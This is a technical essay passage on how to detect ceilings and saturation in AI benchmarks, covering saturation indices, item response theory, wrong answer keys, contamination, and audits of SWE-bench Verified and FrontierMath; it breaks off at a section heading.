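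These counts depend heavily on the index's use of the square root of the number of items. Suppose the best model scores 95 per cent and the fifth-best 93 per cent on 1,000 items. By default, the index treats the test as if it had about 32 items, the square root of 1,000. The standard error is then 6.0 points, R is 0.34 and the index is 0.89, which counts as high. With all 1,000 items, the standard error is 1.06 points, R is 1.88 and the index is 0.03, which counts as low.

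The square root is meant to keep the largest benchmarks from getting very small errors and very low indices, since benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. But a larger test does measure more precisely, and the index should reflect that. A better defence would be that the usual formula understates the error, because many items are near-copies of each other and scores also vary with the harness. Some reduction in n is therefore reasonable, but there is no particular reason to reduce 1,000 items to 32.

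Akhtar and colleagues checked the effect of this choice. Using the full n barely changed the order of the benchmarks (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3 per cent of them stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. One of their examples is MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems on which the best model scored 99.2 per cent and the fifth-best 98.2. Its index is 0.92 by default, but about 0.14 with the full n. The index is therefore more trustworthy for ranking benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

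The categories also fit poorly with the paper's test of whether models are statistically indistinguishable, which is whether R is at most 1.96. Any index above about 0.02 meets that condition. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, has an index of 0.22, which the paper describes as low saturation with strong discriminative power. Yet its R is 1.23, so the best and fifth-best models on it are indistinguishable by the R criterion.

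The bigger problem is that the index doesn't measure how close scores are to a ceiling. It uses the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the best model is always at it, however low its score. If the best and fifth-best models score 31 and 29 per cent on 1,000 items, the default index is 0.97. That is higher than for scores of 95 and 93 per cent, because random error is larger in the middle of the range. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, has an index of 0.99 although its leading models score only about 79 per cent. The paper describes this as stagnation, but the index puts LiveBench in the top saturation category. The benchmarks that the paper counts as saturated, nearly half of the total, may therefore include some that have only stagnated.

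The index can also miss a ceiling, because it uses only two of the five scores. If four models score between 99.3 and 99.5 per cent on 1,000 items and the fifth scores 90, the index is only 0.05, even though the test can't rank the four leaders.

### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues also looked for properties associated with a high index, including age. Among benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9 per cent had an index of at least 0.7, compared with 54.5 per cent of those more than 60 months old. This trend is not statistically significant by itself, although age and test size were the most consistent predictors in a regression that included the other properties. Older benchmarks may have higher indices because developers have had more time to train for them, but the data can't show whether that is the reason.

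Larger tests had lower indices, partly because the formula for the index includes the number of items. With scores of 95 and 93 per cent, the index is 0.97 for 100 items, 0.89 for 1,000 and 0.70 for 10,000. More items help to separate models, but the regression would probably have found some effect of size even if scores were equally close on large and small benchmarks.

Keeping test questions secret should slow saturation if models otherwise see the answers in training. A study of 60 benchmarks rejected this hypothesis because public and private benchmarks had similar saturation indices, but only four of the benchmarks were private, which is too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. Even if the true rate of saturation were one in two for public benchmarks and one in four for private ones, which would be a large benefit, at least two of four private benchmarks would still be saturated about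 a quarter of the time.

Benchmarks written by experts had lower saturation indices than others of similar age, which suggests that writing questions carefully helps delay saturation. The paper names ARC-AGI as one that had resisted saturation, but ten entries are now tied on its oldest version, so such findings can go out of date quickly.

### Looking at each item

One needs the table of responses, not just the total scores, to see which items have stopped separating the leading models. Suppose five models, J to N, take five items, and 1 stands for a pass.

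| Item | J | K | L | M | N | Pass rate | Variance | Correlation with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0 | undefined |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 60% | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20% | 0.16 | −0.13 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% | 0.16 | −0.69 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | | | |

L, M and N tie on four out of five, so the totals look like a plateau at 80 per cent.

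An item has reached its ceiling for a group of models when every model passes it. Its variance, the pass rate times the failure rate, is then zero, so it can't be used to tell which model is better. Such items are easy to find in human tests too. In *Development of a spatial skills test for 4th grade primary school students*, every child answered one item correctly, and the researchers marked it for review.

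Items 2 and 3 separate J and K from the other models, but they do not distinguish among the three leaders, L, M and N, which pass both. The overall pass rate of 60 per cent on item 3 obscures this ceiling. If the leaders are the models of interest, the relevant figure is the pass rate among them, which is 100 per cent.

The last column shows the correlation, across models, between the result on an item and the total on the other items. Including the item in the total would partly correlate it with itself. A good item has a positive correlation, because models that do well on the rest of the test tend to pass it. Items 2 and 5 have the same pass rate and variance, but only the weakest model fails item 2, while only N, which has the best total on the other four items, fails item 5. Item 5 may have a wrong answer key, or N may have failed it by chance.

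Item 4 is the only item that L and M fail, and its correlation is also slightly negative. The cause is item 5. N passes item 4 but fails item 5, which leaves it tied with L and M and makes item 4 look unreliable. Without item 5, the correlation of item 4 rises to 0.38 and N leads with four out of four. If we remove item 4 instead, the correlation of item 5 is still −0.38. Deleting all the items with negative correlations at once would therefore discard the only useful evidence about the leaders. It is safer to examine the worst item first, decide what to do with it and then recalculate.

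Five models are far too few for such correlations to be reliable, and N's lead rests on a single item. The method is more dependable with more models. Land and Bikel's *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses 114 models and calculates this correlation separately within each part of a benchmark. It first estimates the models' abilities from the 16,300 items with correlations above 0.2, then holds those abilities fixed while estimating the properties of the other 2,864 items. This keeps doubtful items from distorting the scale without assuming that they are all bad.

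### Items on which every model agrees

Before fitting anything, Land and Bikel removed 1,685 of their 20,986 items, or 8 per cent, because every generative model gave the same answer. All the models got most of these items right, and all of them disagreed with the answer key on the rest. The models ranged from one with 0.8 billion parameters to leading commercial systems, so an item that all of them pass is very easy.

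The removed items were unevenly spread. The following figures also include a few items that the researchers dropped because the models' most common answer was invalid or tied.

| Part of the benchmark | Items | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, easy safety items | 1,050 | 359 | 34% |
| RewardBench, safety items | 583 | 185 | 32% |
| RewardBench 2, safety items | 337 | 9 | 3% |
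| GSM8K, multiple-choice version | 1,317 | 21 | 2% |
| GPQA Diamond | 165 | 0 | 0% |

RM-Bench and both versions of RewardBench test whether a model can pick the best of several responses. In RM-Bench and the original RewardBench, about a third of the safety items didn't distinguish between any of the generative models. RewardBench 2 had far fewer such items, so the problem is avoidable in safety questions.

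The 2 per cent for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, shows how strict the criterion is, since one failure by the weakest model in the panel is enough to keep an item in. In the five-model table, only one item gets the same result from all five models, but three get the same result from L, M and N. The share of items that all the leading models pass is probably much higher than 8 per cent.

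Removing constant items makes a test cheaper to run, but it doesn't create headroom. Suppose two models score 97 and 95 on a test of 100 items, 30 of which every model passes. On the remaining 70 items, they score 95.7 and 92.9 per cent. The gap has widened from 2 percentage points to 2.9, but the models' scores still differ by only two items.

### Headroom at the leaders' ability

A constant item is an extreme case. More often, the best models pass an item nearly every time. How much information the item still provides about them depends on the slope of its curve at their ability. With a discrimination of a = 1, the slope at the best model's ability is 0.25 for an item whose difficulty matches that ability, but 0.007 for an item five logits easier.

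In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) calculate this slope for 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, using the ability of the best model in their study. They call it the item's headroom, and they also calculate item information. Their responses came from 12 models, including DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 1.5 and some deliberately weak ones.

Headroom was low on most of the benchmarks, and the best models had reached or nearly reached the top of the curve on a substantial share of the items. Even the harder benchmarks had many items with difficulties of about 1, while the best models had abilities above 3. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had the most headroom on average, and GSM8K had the least.

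The ranking by discrimination was almost the reverse of the rankings by headroom and information. GSM8K came second out of 11 for discrimination but last for both of those, while GPQA Diamond came last for discrimination but first for both. One would expect this if many highly discriminating items are now too easy for the best models.

Zhou and colleagues chose small sets of items and compared the scores models got on them. The 400 items with the highest discrimination spread out the full group of models more than any other set did. When the researchers left out the weak models, the variance of the scores on those same items was zero to four decimal places, so the items separated strong models from weak ones but not from each other.

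Choosing items by information worked much better. The researchers compared each ranking of the strong models with one based on people's preferences between the models' answers, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.24 with all the items and 0.90 with the 1,000 most informative. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. With seven models, a τ of 0.90 would mean that 20 of the 21 possible pairs were in the same order, and 0.24 would mean that 13 were. Human preference also differs from ability in mathematics or science.

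The estimates for individual items are less trustworthy than the overall pattern because the study fits four properties to each item, including a lower and an upper limit on the pass rate, from only 12 right-or-wrong responses. The finding about headroom also depends on the models available at the time. GPQA Diamond had the most room left for the models in this study, but two leading models have since tied on it.

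### A map of items and models

Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, so one can plot them side by side and see how far up the scale the items go. The table below shows this for an invented example in which 20 models take a test of 100 Rasch items.

| Position on the scale (logits) | Items with this difficulty | Models with this ability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 to 3 | 2 | 4 |
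| 1 to 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 0 to 1 | 25 | 5 |
| −1 to 0 | 40 | 3 |
| −2 to −1 | 25 | 0 |

No items are at the level of the top three models, and 90 of the 100 items are more than two logits below them. If each item is in the middle of its band, a model with an ability of 3.5 is expected to score 96.4. The standard error of its ability estimate is 0.56, compared with 0.22 for a model at 0. The ten hardest items provide 38 per cent of the information about the model at 3.5, so a mistake in the answer key for one of those ten would matter much more than a mistake elsewhere.

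The map also shows how difficult any new items should be. Doubling the test's length with another 100 items of difficulty between −1 and 0 would measure the top three models only slightly more precisely.

Such a map leaves out items that every model passes, because they have no finite difficulty, just as a model with a perfect score has no finite ability. If software drops these items before fitting, the test will look better matched to the models than it is. Researchers should count these items separately and list them below the map's bottom row.

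### Items that are dead only for the leaders

An item that can't distinguish between the strongest models may still distinguish between weaker ones. In the invented test, an item with a difficulty of −0.5 gives about 14 times as much information about a model with an ability of −0.5 as about one with an ability of 3.5 (0.25 units versus 0.018). Someone choosing a small model to run on a phone, or following a model through early training, may need the items that a frontier laboratory would delete.

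Tests for humans are often kept despite a ceiling because they still distinguish among low scorers. *Measuring Comprehensive, General Health Literacy in the General Adult Population* describes a questionnaire used in 17 countries, in most of which the top quarter of respondents score at or close to the maximum. The researchers still consider it sensitive to differences among people with low health literacy, whom health services presumably most want to identify.

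Calling an item "dead" is misleading without saying for which models. Deleting it can also create a floor effect, because a test made up only of items at the level of the strongest models is too hard to distinguish between weaker ones. If cost is a concern, an adaptive test can keep the easy items in the bank and skip them when a model is clearly too strong for them.

### A checklist

1. Decide which systems the test has to separate, and how small a difference matters. Do this before looking at the scores.
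2. Count the different scores among the leading systems. Note how far the best one is from the highest score that a perfectly able system could get, which may be below 100 per cent.
3. For each pair of leaders, count the items that only one of them passes. If these split roughly evenly, the test hasn't separated the pair. If there are hardly any, it has little left to separate them with.
4. Sort the items into those that all the leaders pass, those that all of them fail and those with mixed results. If nearly all are in the first group, the test is saturated for these systems. If many are in the second, read some of them to find out whether they are hard or faulty.
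5. Correlate each mixed item with the rest of the test, using every system that has taken it. Examine the most negative item by hand, correct or remove it if necessary, and recalculate before going on to the next.
6. If enough systems have taken the test, fit an item response model and calculate the standard error at the leaders' ability. If two leaders would have to differ by much more than the amount chosen in step 1 before the test could reliably detect it, the test has reached its ceiling for that purpose.
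7. Repeat from step 2 whenever a new system takes the lead.

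## What if the highest reachable score is below 100 per cent?

Suppose a quiz's answer key lists Sydney as the capital of Australia. Anyone who correctly answers Canberra loses the point. Faults like this lower a test's attainable maximum, the highest score a perfectly able system could expect. A leading system may then have reached the test's ceiling even though its score still seems to leave room for improvement.

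A perfect system loses the whole point on an item whose answer key is wrong. If an item has two equally good answers and the key accepts only one, the system loses half a point on average. If the grader rejects one correct answer in ten, the system loses an average of a tenth of a point per item.

### A test with 5 per cent wrong keys

Suppose five of the 100 easy items, all of difficulty 0, have wrong answer keys. The systems write out their answers instead of choosing from a list, so a mistake almost never matches a wrong key. The last column below shows the ability an analyst would estimate under the Rasch model without knowing about the wrong keys.

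| True ability | Expected score, all keys right | Expected score, five keys wrong | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 47.5 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 88.1 | 83.7 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 98.2 | 93.3 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 99.8 | 94.8 | 2.9 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 95 | 2.9 |

The wrong keys hardly affect the estimate for an average system, but they cap the estimate for even a perfect one at 2.9 logits. Models A and B have true abilities of 6 and 4 logits, but their estimates differ by only about a quarter of a logit.

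In practice, nobody knows the attainable maximum exactly. If experts check 200 randomly chosen items from a large test and find ten with wrong answer keys, the best estimate of the error rate is 5 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.4 to 9.0 per cent. The maximum could therefore be anywhere from 91.0 to 97.6 per cent. A system that scores 94 per cent might have no headroom left or more than three points of it.

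*TamilEOT* (Santhoshkumar, 2026) makes this kind of estimate for a data set of Tamil telephone calls, on which a detector must judge whether a speaker has finished talking. A language model labelled the recordings, and a comparison with a human listener suggested that 97.1 per cent of the labels were right. A detector that scored much above that would have to be matching some of the model's errors. The estimate rests on one person's judgement of 197 clips, so it could easily be off by a percentage point or two. This doesn't matter much yet, because the best detector scores 86.1 per cent.

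### Scores above the maximum

To score 97 on the test with five wrong keys, a system must give the same wrong answer as the key at least twice. This would be very unlikely by chance, even on a multiple-choice version with four options. If a strong system gets 2 per cent of items wrong and picks one of the three wrong options at random each time, it will match two or more of the five wrong keys about once in 2,300 attempts.

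Contamination, where the test's questions or answers get into the training data, would make such matches much more likely. Over-fitting would too, because developers who repeatedly adjust a system to do better on one benchmark may train it to reproduce the labellers' habits, including their mistakes, even if the answer key is never in its training data.

A score above the maximum is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove contamination, because the system may have made the same mistakes as whoever wrote the answer key.

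The total score is also a crude check. A system could match all five wrong keys, fail seven sound items and score 93, which looks unremarkable. Counting how often each system agrees with the keys known to be wrong is more informative.

### The four-parameter model

Item response theory can give each item its own maximum. The four-parameter model is

P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b))

The lower asymptote, c, is the probability that a very weak system passes the item, for example 0.25 if it guesses among four options. The upper asymptote, d, is the probability that an arbitrarily able system is scored correct. Setting c to 0 and d to 1 gives the two-parameter model. The difficulty, b, is the ability at which P is halfway between c and d. If c = 0.25, d = 0.95, a = 1 and b = 0, a system passes 60 per cent of the time at ability 0, 92 per cent at ability 3 and 94.8 per cent at ability 6.

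*An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model*, a 1981 report by Barton and Lord, introduced the model. It was meant to allow for careless mistakes by able people, so d would usually be only slightly below 1. A wrong answer key can push d close to 0.

Even a small reduction in d greatly reduces how much an item reveals about strong systems. Zhou and colleagues give the information of an item in this model as

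I(θ) = a²(P − c)²(d − P)² / ((d − c)²P(1 − P))

The table uses this formula for an item with a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.

| Ability | Information if d = 1 | Information if d = 0.95 | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.226 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.0177 | 0.0045 | 75% |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 | 96% |

When even a perfect system fails 5 per cent of the time, a failure is weak evidence that a system lacks ability. An upper asymptote below 100 per cent can also make two effects appear to interact when they don't.

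A test of 100 items that all have d = 0.95 has an attainable maximum of 95, and so does a test with 95 sound items and five with wrong keys. The second test is much easier to repair, because anyone who finds the five bad items can delete them and lose only a twentieth of the information the test would have had with correct keys.

### Finding wrong keys from the responses

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* uses the upper asymptote to find such items in seven benchmarks, based on results from 114 models. Four of the benchmarks test how models choose between responses, as RM-Bench does, and the other three are multiple-choice tests of science and mathematics.

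Estimating everything at once would involve about 80,000 parameters, and the fitting procedure could easily settle on a poor solution. Land and Bikel therefore estimate the models' abilities first and hold them fixed while fitting the items. In the first stage, they assume that d is 1 for every item they use. In the second, they estimate all four parameters separately for each of 19,164 items.

Searching for items with a low estimated d has two problems. The estimate was above 0.999 for 12,357 items and below 0.001 for 151, so the items within either group are hard to rank. The estimates can also be badly wrong. One mislabelled item got a d of 0.73, although a fit from a different starting point found a curve that falls to zero.

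The researchers therefore fit each item twice more, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. With d = 1, the chance of agreeing with the key rises with ability. With d = 0, the formula becomes

P = c(1 − σ(a(θ − b)))

which falls from c towards zero, so the best models are the least likely to agree with the key. The indicator is the difference between the two fits in average log-likelihood per model:

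Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

A positive value means that the falling curve fits better. Suppose three of the five weakest models agree with the key and none of the five strongest do. The best-fitting rising curve is almost flat at 0.3, with an average log-likelihood of −0.61. A steeply falling curve can be close to 0.6 for the weak models and 0 for the strong ones, with an average of −0.34. The difference is 0.27, so the method would flag the item.

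One real item with a Δℓ of 0.158 is about business etiquette in Japan. The response marked as better in the key includes the claim that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings.

The method flagged 874 items, about 5 per cent of those fitted. Of the 200 with the highest Δℓ, excluding items where both responses were defensible, 95 per cent were mislabelled according to a set of reference labels. Of all 874, 81 per cent were either mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3 per cent of unflagged items.

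A much simpler method ranks items by how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the key. It did nearly as well, with a figure of 91.5 per cent for the top 200. Most of the evidence is in the disagreement of strong models, which anyone with a table of responses can check without fitting a curve. The advantage of Δℓ also nearly disappeared when the researchers reduced the panel to 15 models.

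The method flagged the keys of under 1 per cent of the multiple-choice mathematics items as wrong, but 32 per cent of those for the hard chat items in RM-Bench. Each hard chat item pairs a short response with a detailed one into which the benchmark's builders had inserted an error. The key always marks the short response as better, but the detail it lacks sometimes matters more than the error. If all the flagged keys were wrong, a perfect judge would score only about 68 per cent on the hard chat items.

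### How far to trust the flags

The reference labels came largely from GPT-5.4, which read strong models' arguments for and against each key and decided which side was right. The 95 per cent therefore measures agreement with GPT-5.4, not with established truth. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models, but removing it from the panel barely changed the ranking. A misconception that many strong models share is a more serious problem, because it would distort both the indicator and the reference labels.

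A low d can also mean that an item is too hard for every model in the panel. The method flagged six of the 165 items from GPQA Diamond. Land and Bikel count these as false alarms because experts wrote the questions and two other experts had to answer each one correctly. Weak models guess almost at random on such items, while stronger ones choose the same plausible wrong answer, so the responses alone can't show whether the item is too hard or its answer key is wrong.

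An item that every current model fails may be one of the few that can show the next improvement. Automatically deleting every item with a low d will raise the attainable maximum but may also remove the test's remaining headroom. It is better to check the flagged items by hand.

### A model that agreed with the wrong keys

The flagged items also provide the contamination check described earlier. The panel included six reward models, which score other models' responses and are often used in training. One of them, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the key on 78 per cent of the preference items with detected mislabels, compared with 38 per cent for its peers.

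If 5 per cent of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, and one system matches those wrong keys 40 percentage points more often than another, it gains two percentage points on the other in total score. That could decide the order of the leading systems when their scores are close to the ceiling.

Skywork's developers trained the model on 40 million pairs of responses from public preference data, which could have included benchmark items. The model may instead have learned the same labelling habits without seeing the items, or its developers may have chosen versions that did well on the benchmarks. They haven't released the training data for this generation of models, so outsiders can't check for overlap.

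### Does every item need its own upper asymptote?

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared models with one to four parameters per item on eight safety benchmarks. They used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which measures how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for each parameter. No model with more than two parameters per item had the best BIC on any benchmark. The upper asymptote can still help find wrong keys, because BIC only tests whether extra parameters improve the overall fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

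BIC compares the statistical models with and without an upper asymptote for every item. With about 170 AI models, it favours an extra parameter only if that parameter raises twice the log-likelihood by more than 5.1. Suppose a benchmark has 300 items, and 15 of them have keys as bad as the one for the question about Japan. An asymptote for each of the 15 raises twice the log-likelihood by about 54 (2 × 170 × 0.158), or roughly 810 in total. But the penalty for adding asymptotes to all 300 items is about 1,540, so BIC would probably favour the model without them. For any one of the 15 items, however, an improvement of 54 against a penalty of 5.1 is overwhelming evidence that something is wrong.

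The comparison on the safety benchmarks also has a fitting problem. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the published figures imply that adding a lower asymptote improved twice the log-likelihood by about 650, while adding both asymptotes improved it by only about 290. The second improvement can't be smaller if both models were fitted optimally, because the model with both asymptotes includes the model with only a lower one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute this to fitting up to 5,000 parameters to about 170 response patterns. Their result is good evidence against fitting the full model to data of this size, but it doesn't show that a perfectly safe system could pass every item.

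Safety benchmarks may also have different faults, because most of them use an automated judge instead of an answer key, and a judge that is too lenient raises the lower asymptote. HarmBench was the only one of the eight on which the model that included a lower asymptote did better by AIC, a less strict criterion.

Zhou and colleagues report that their method, which uses neural networks to estimate the parameters, works best with all four. The evidence is weak because it comes from only 12 models.

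A reasonable compromise is to estimate abilities with the two-parameter model and then check separately for items that the strongest systems tend to fail. The clearest cases can be found from the model's own estimates, because an item with a wrong key usually has low or negative discrimination. When Land and Bikel ranked items this way, 95 per cent of the top 100 were mislabelled, but only 72.5 per cent of the top 200.

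### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems based on real bug reports. A system changes the code to fix each bug, and the fix counts as correct if the new code passes tests hidden from the system. The best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent over six months, so progress seemed to be slowing.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent (about 82 problems). In one case, the tests require a function called get_annotation, a name that the problem description never mentions, so a system that fixes the bug with a function of any other name fails. Other tests check for features that the description doesn't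 ask for.

If no system could pass those 82 problems, the highest reachable score would be 83.6 per cent. The leading score of 80.9 would be less than three points below that maximum, rather than 19 points below 100. This calculation is rough because OpenAI describes the flawed problems as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a system could sometimes guess what the tests require.

A system could also pass a faulty test by remembering what it requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the later version of the software that introduced it. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of the original fixes or problem descriptions. Faulty tests were therefore lowering scores while contamination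 was raising them, and the total score can't show how large either effect was.

OpenAI sells coding models, so it has an interest in how people judge coding benchmarks. But in this case it was criticizing a benchmark it had created, SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them to be broken, while a separate group of engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew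 its recommendation.

If no system could pass the 200 broken tasks, the highest possible score would be 72.6 per cent, but the leading score is 80.3 per cent. Part of the explanation is that some broken tasks have tests so lax that incomplete fixes pass. The agents put these at 4.1 per cent of the benchmark and the engineers at 9.4 per cent. Counting them as passable raises the maximum to 76.7 per cent on the agents' figures or 75.3 per cent on the engineers', both still below the leading score.

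The leading system must therefore have passed at least 26 tasks that the agents judged to be broken in other ways, or 36 by the engineers' count. It may have guessed unstated requirements from the surrounding code, or its training data may have included some of the fixes. OpenAI had earlier found some contamination on SWE-Bench Pro, though much less than on SWE-bench Verified. The reviewers may also have called too many tasks broken. It would help to know which broken tasks each system passed.

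### The correction of FrontierMath

Expert mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's problems, but many failures on them were due to errors in the benchmark. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 42 per cent of the problems had errors and that the new version has 338 problems.

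Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records an earlier correction of two faulty problems, found in January 2026. On one, the grader had wrongly rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2. On the other, the problem statement was wrong. When Epoch AI gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10 per cent on Tier 4, only two solved it. Correcting an item can therefore reveal ability that models already had, or produce a sound item that most models still fail.

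In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the new version of FrontierMath "shows a significant increase in AI math capabilities". For models that had also taken the old version, only the measured scores increased, since correcting a benchmark doesn't make a model better at mathematics. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news digest that relays Epoch AI's posts, says that scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar. That would be expected if the faulty problems had lowered all the models' scores by similar amounts.

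The correction also restored headroom, because a system can now get credit for solving problems that it could only fail before. How much headroom is left depends on how many errors the review missed. If a system scores 88 per cent without having seen the answers, those errors can make at most about 12 per cent of the problems impossible to pass.

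## When can item response models fitted to AI systems be trusted?

Most of the worked examples so far took the difficulty of each item as known. On a real AI benchmark, analysts must estimate the difficulties from the responses of the same systems they want to measure. This works well for an exam that thousands of unrelated students take, but a benchmark may have results from only a few dozen systems, many of them closely related.

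### What the models assume

The simplest item response models assume that one trait explains how well a system does on every item. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, tested this assumption using the responses of 1,000 openly available language models to MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They compared a one-trait fit with a two-trait fit, which had one trait for science and mathematics subjects and another for everything else. The two traits had a correlation of 0.965, but the two-trait fit still predicted held-out responses better.

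Science ability and the other ability are so highly correlated (0.965) that the difference between them hardly matters when comparing a small language model with a large one. But a model's science ability still typically differs from what its other ability predicts by about a quarter of a standard deviation (√(1 − 0.965²) = 0.26), and the leading models may be closer together than that. When Paquin and Jain picked the top 50 models by total score, they missed about 22 per cent of the models that belonged in the top 50 for science.

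Item response models also assume that answers to different items are independent among systems of the same ability. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI systems systematically violate this assumption, because changes in wording, formatting or settings can shift their answers in a consistent direction. One team usually writes all of a benchmark's questions in a similar style. A system that handles that style badly will lose points throughout the test, which will lower its estimated ability.

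Items must also have stable properties. If the answer to a difficult question leaks onto the internet, the question becomes easy for systems trained later, whatever their ability. The system being tested can change too. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues queried a commercially hosted model twice, two months apart, and its results differed on 33.6 per cent of the items in a truthfulness benchmark. They expected only about 2 per cent from ordinary variation, so the company had probably changed the model without changing its name.

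Finally, the sample must include enough systems, and they must be spread out along the scale. Suppose 20 models have an ability of −3, another 20 have an ability of 3, and none are in between. If the discrimination is 2, an item of difficulty −1 gets 20.4 passes on average, and an item of difficulty 1 gets 19.6. The items are two logits apart, but nearly all the strong models pass both and nearly all the weak ones fail both, so the responses hardly show which item is harder.

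### Few systems and many items

The table below gives the standard error of an item's difficulty, in logits, for different numbers of models. The figures apply when the item's discrimination is 1 and the models' abilities are known and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Item difficulty | 15 models | 50 models | 200 models | 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
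| −2 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| −4 | 1.59 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.20 |

The easy items that cause a ceiling are also the ones whose difficulty is hardest to estimate, because so few models fail them. With 15 models, there is about a 65 per cent chance that all of them pass an item of difficulty −4.

Real fits are less precise than this, since they have to estimate the abilities and discriminations from the same responses. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes an attempt to fit the two-parameter model to 15 language models. The fit didn't converge, even with a penalty to keep the discriminations near 1. The estimated abilities ran from −15.9 to 11.1 and the difficulties from −31.9 to 25.2. Part of the problem is that the probability of a pass depends only on a(θ − b), so halving every discrimination and doubling every ability and difficulty leaves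 the probabilities unchanged. The Rasch model converged on the same data and preserved the ranking of the 15 models. The paper cites a classical rule that a stable two-parameter fit needs at least 200 test-takers.

Counting models can overstate how much data there is. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models include only 869 distinct ones, which come from 50 combinations of model family and size. If all the models in each combination gave identical answers, the fit would be only as precise as one with 50 models. Their answers vary, so the real precision is between the 50-model column and the last column of the table. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' 192 models are also unevenly distributed, with 36 from Alibaba's Qwen series.

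Paquin and Jain consider this redundancy harmless for estimating item properties. They split their models at random into two groups of 500, and the difficulties estimated from the two groups correlated at 0.992. But a random split puts models from the same family in both groups, so quirks shared within a family affect both sets of estimates in similar ways. The correlation is therefore good evidence that more models from the same leaderboard would give similar difficulties, but weaker evidence that models from a new family would.

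### Simulations with known answers

On a real benchmark, nobody knows the true difficulties, so it is hard to tell how wrong the estimates are. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, therefore used simulations. They took item properties and ability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks and generated artificial responses under three common item response models. They could then compare the estimates with the values they had started from. Across 18,000 simulation conditions, they compared four estimation methods:

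- Marginal maximum likelihood finds the item properties that make the responses most probable, averaging over an assumed distribution of abilities.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of abilities and item properties, which takes a lot of computation.
- Variational inference approximates the same range of plausible values with a simpler distribution that is faster to calculate.
- The neural pseudo-Siamese estimator, introduced by Zhou and colleagues, uses a neural network with one branch for the test-takers and another for the items.

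Classical methods sometimes became infeasible on large benchmarks. Methods that could handle the size sometimes gave unreliable rankings and item properties when there were few models or when abilities weren't normally distributed. These problems matter for AI evaluation because a benchmark often combines thousands of items with few models and clustered abilities.

*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) reports both problems. mirt, a standard program, failed to converge on four of six leaderboard benchmarks, even with data from 2,211 models. Those four had between 1,192 and 12,032 items. py-irt, a faster program based on variational inference, was substantially less accurate than the alternatives in simulations. Qu and colleagues were promoting their own method, but both findings are consistent with those of Jiang and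 colleagues.

Jiang and colleagues generated their responses from item response models, so their simulations mainly test the estimation methods. Errors on real benchmarks could be larger, because real responses may depend on several traits or violate independence.

Methods that report a single value for each item property also do not show how uncertain that value is. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026), which adds uncertainty estimates to the neural estimator, points out that this matters most for items with few contrasting responses. Most items near a ceiling are of this kind.

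### When the best estimate is infinite

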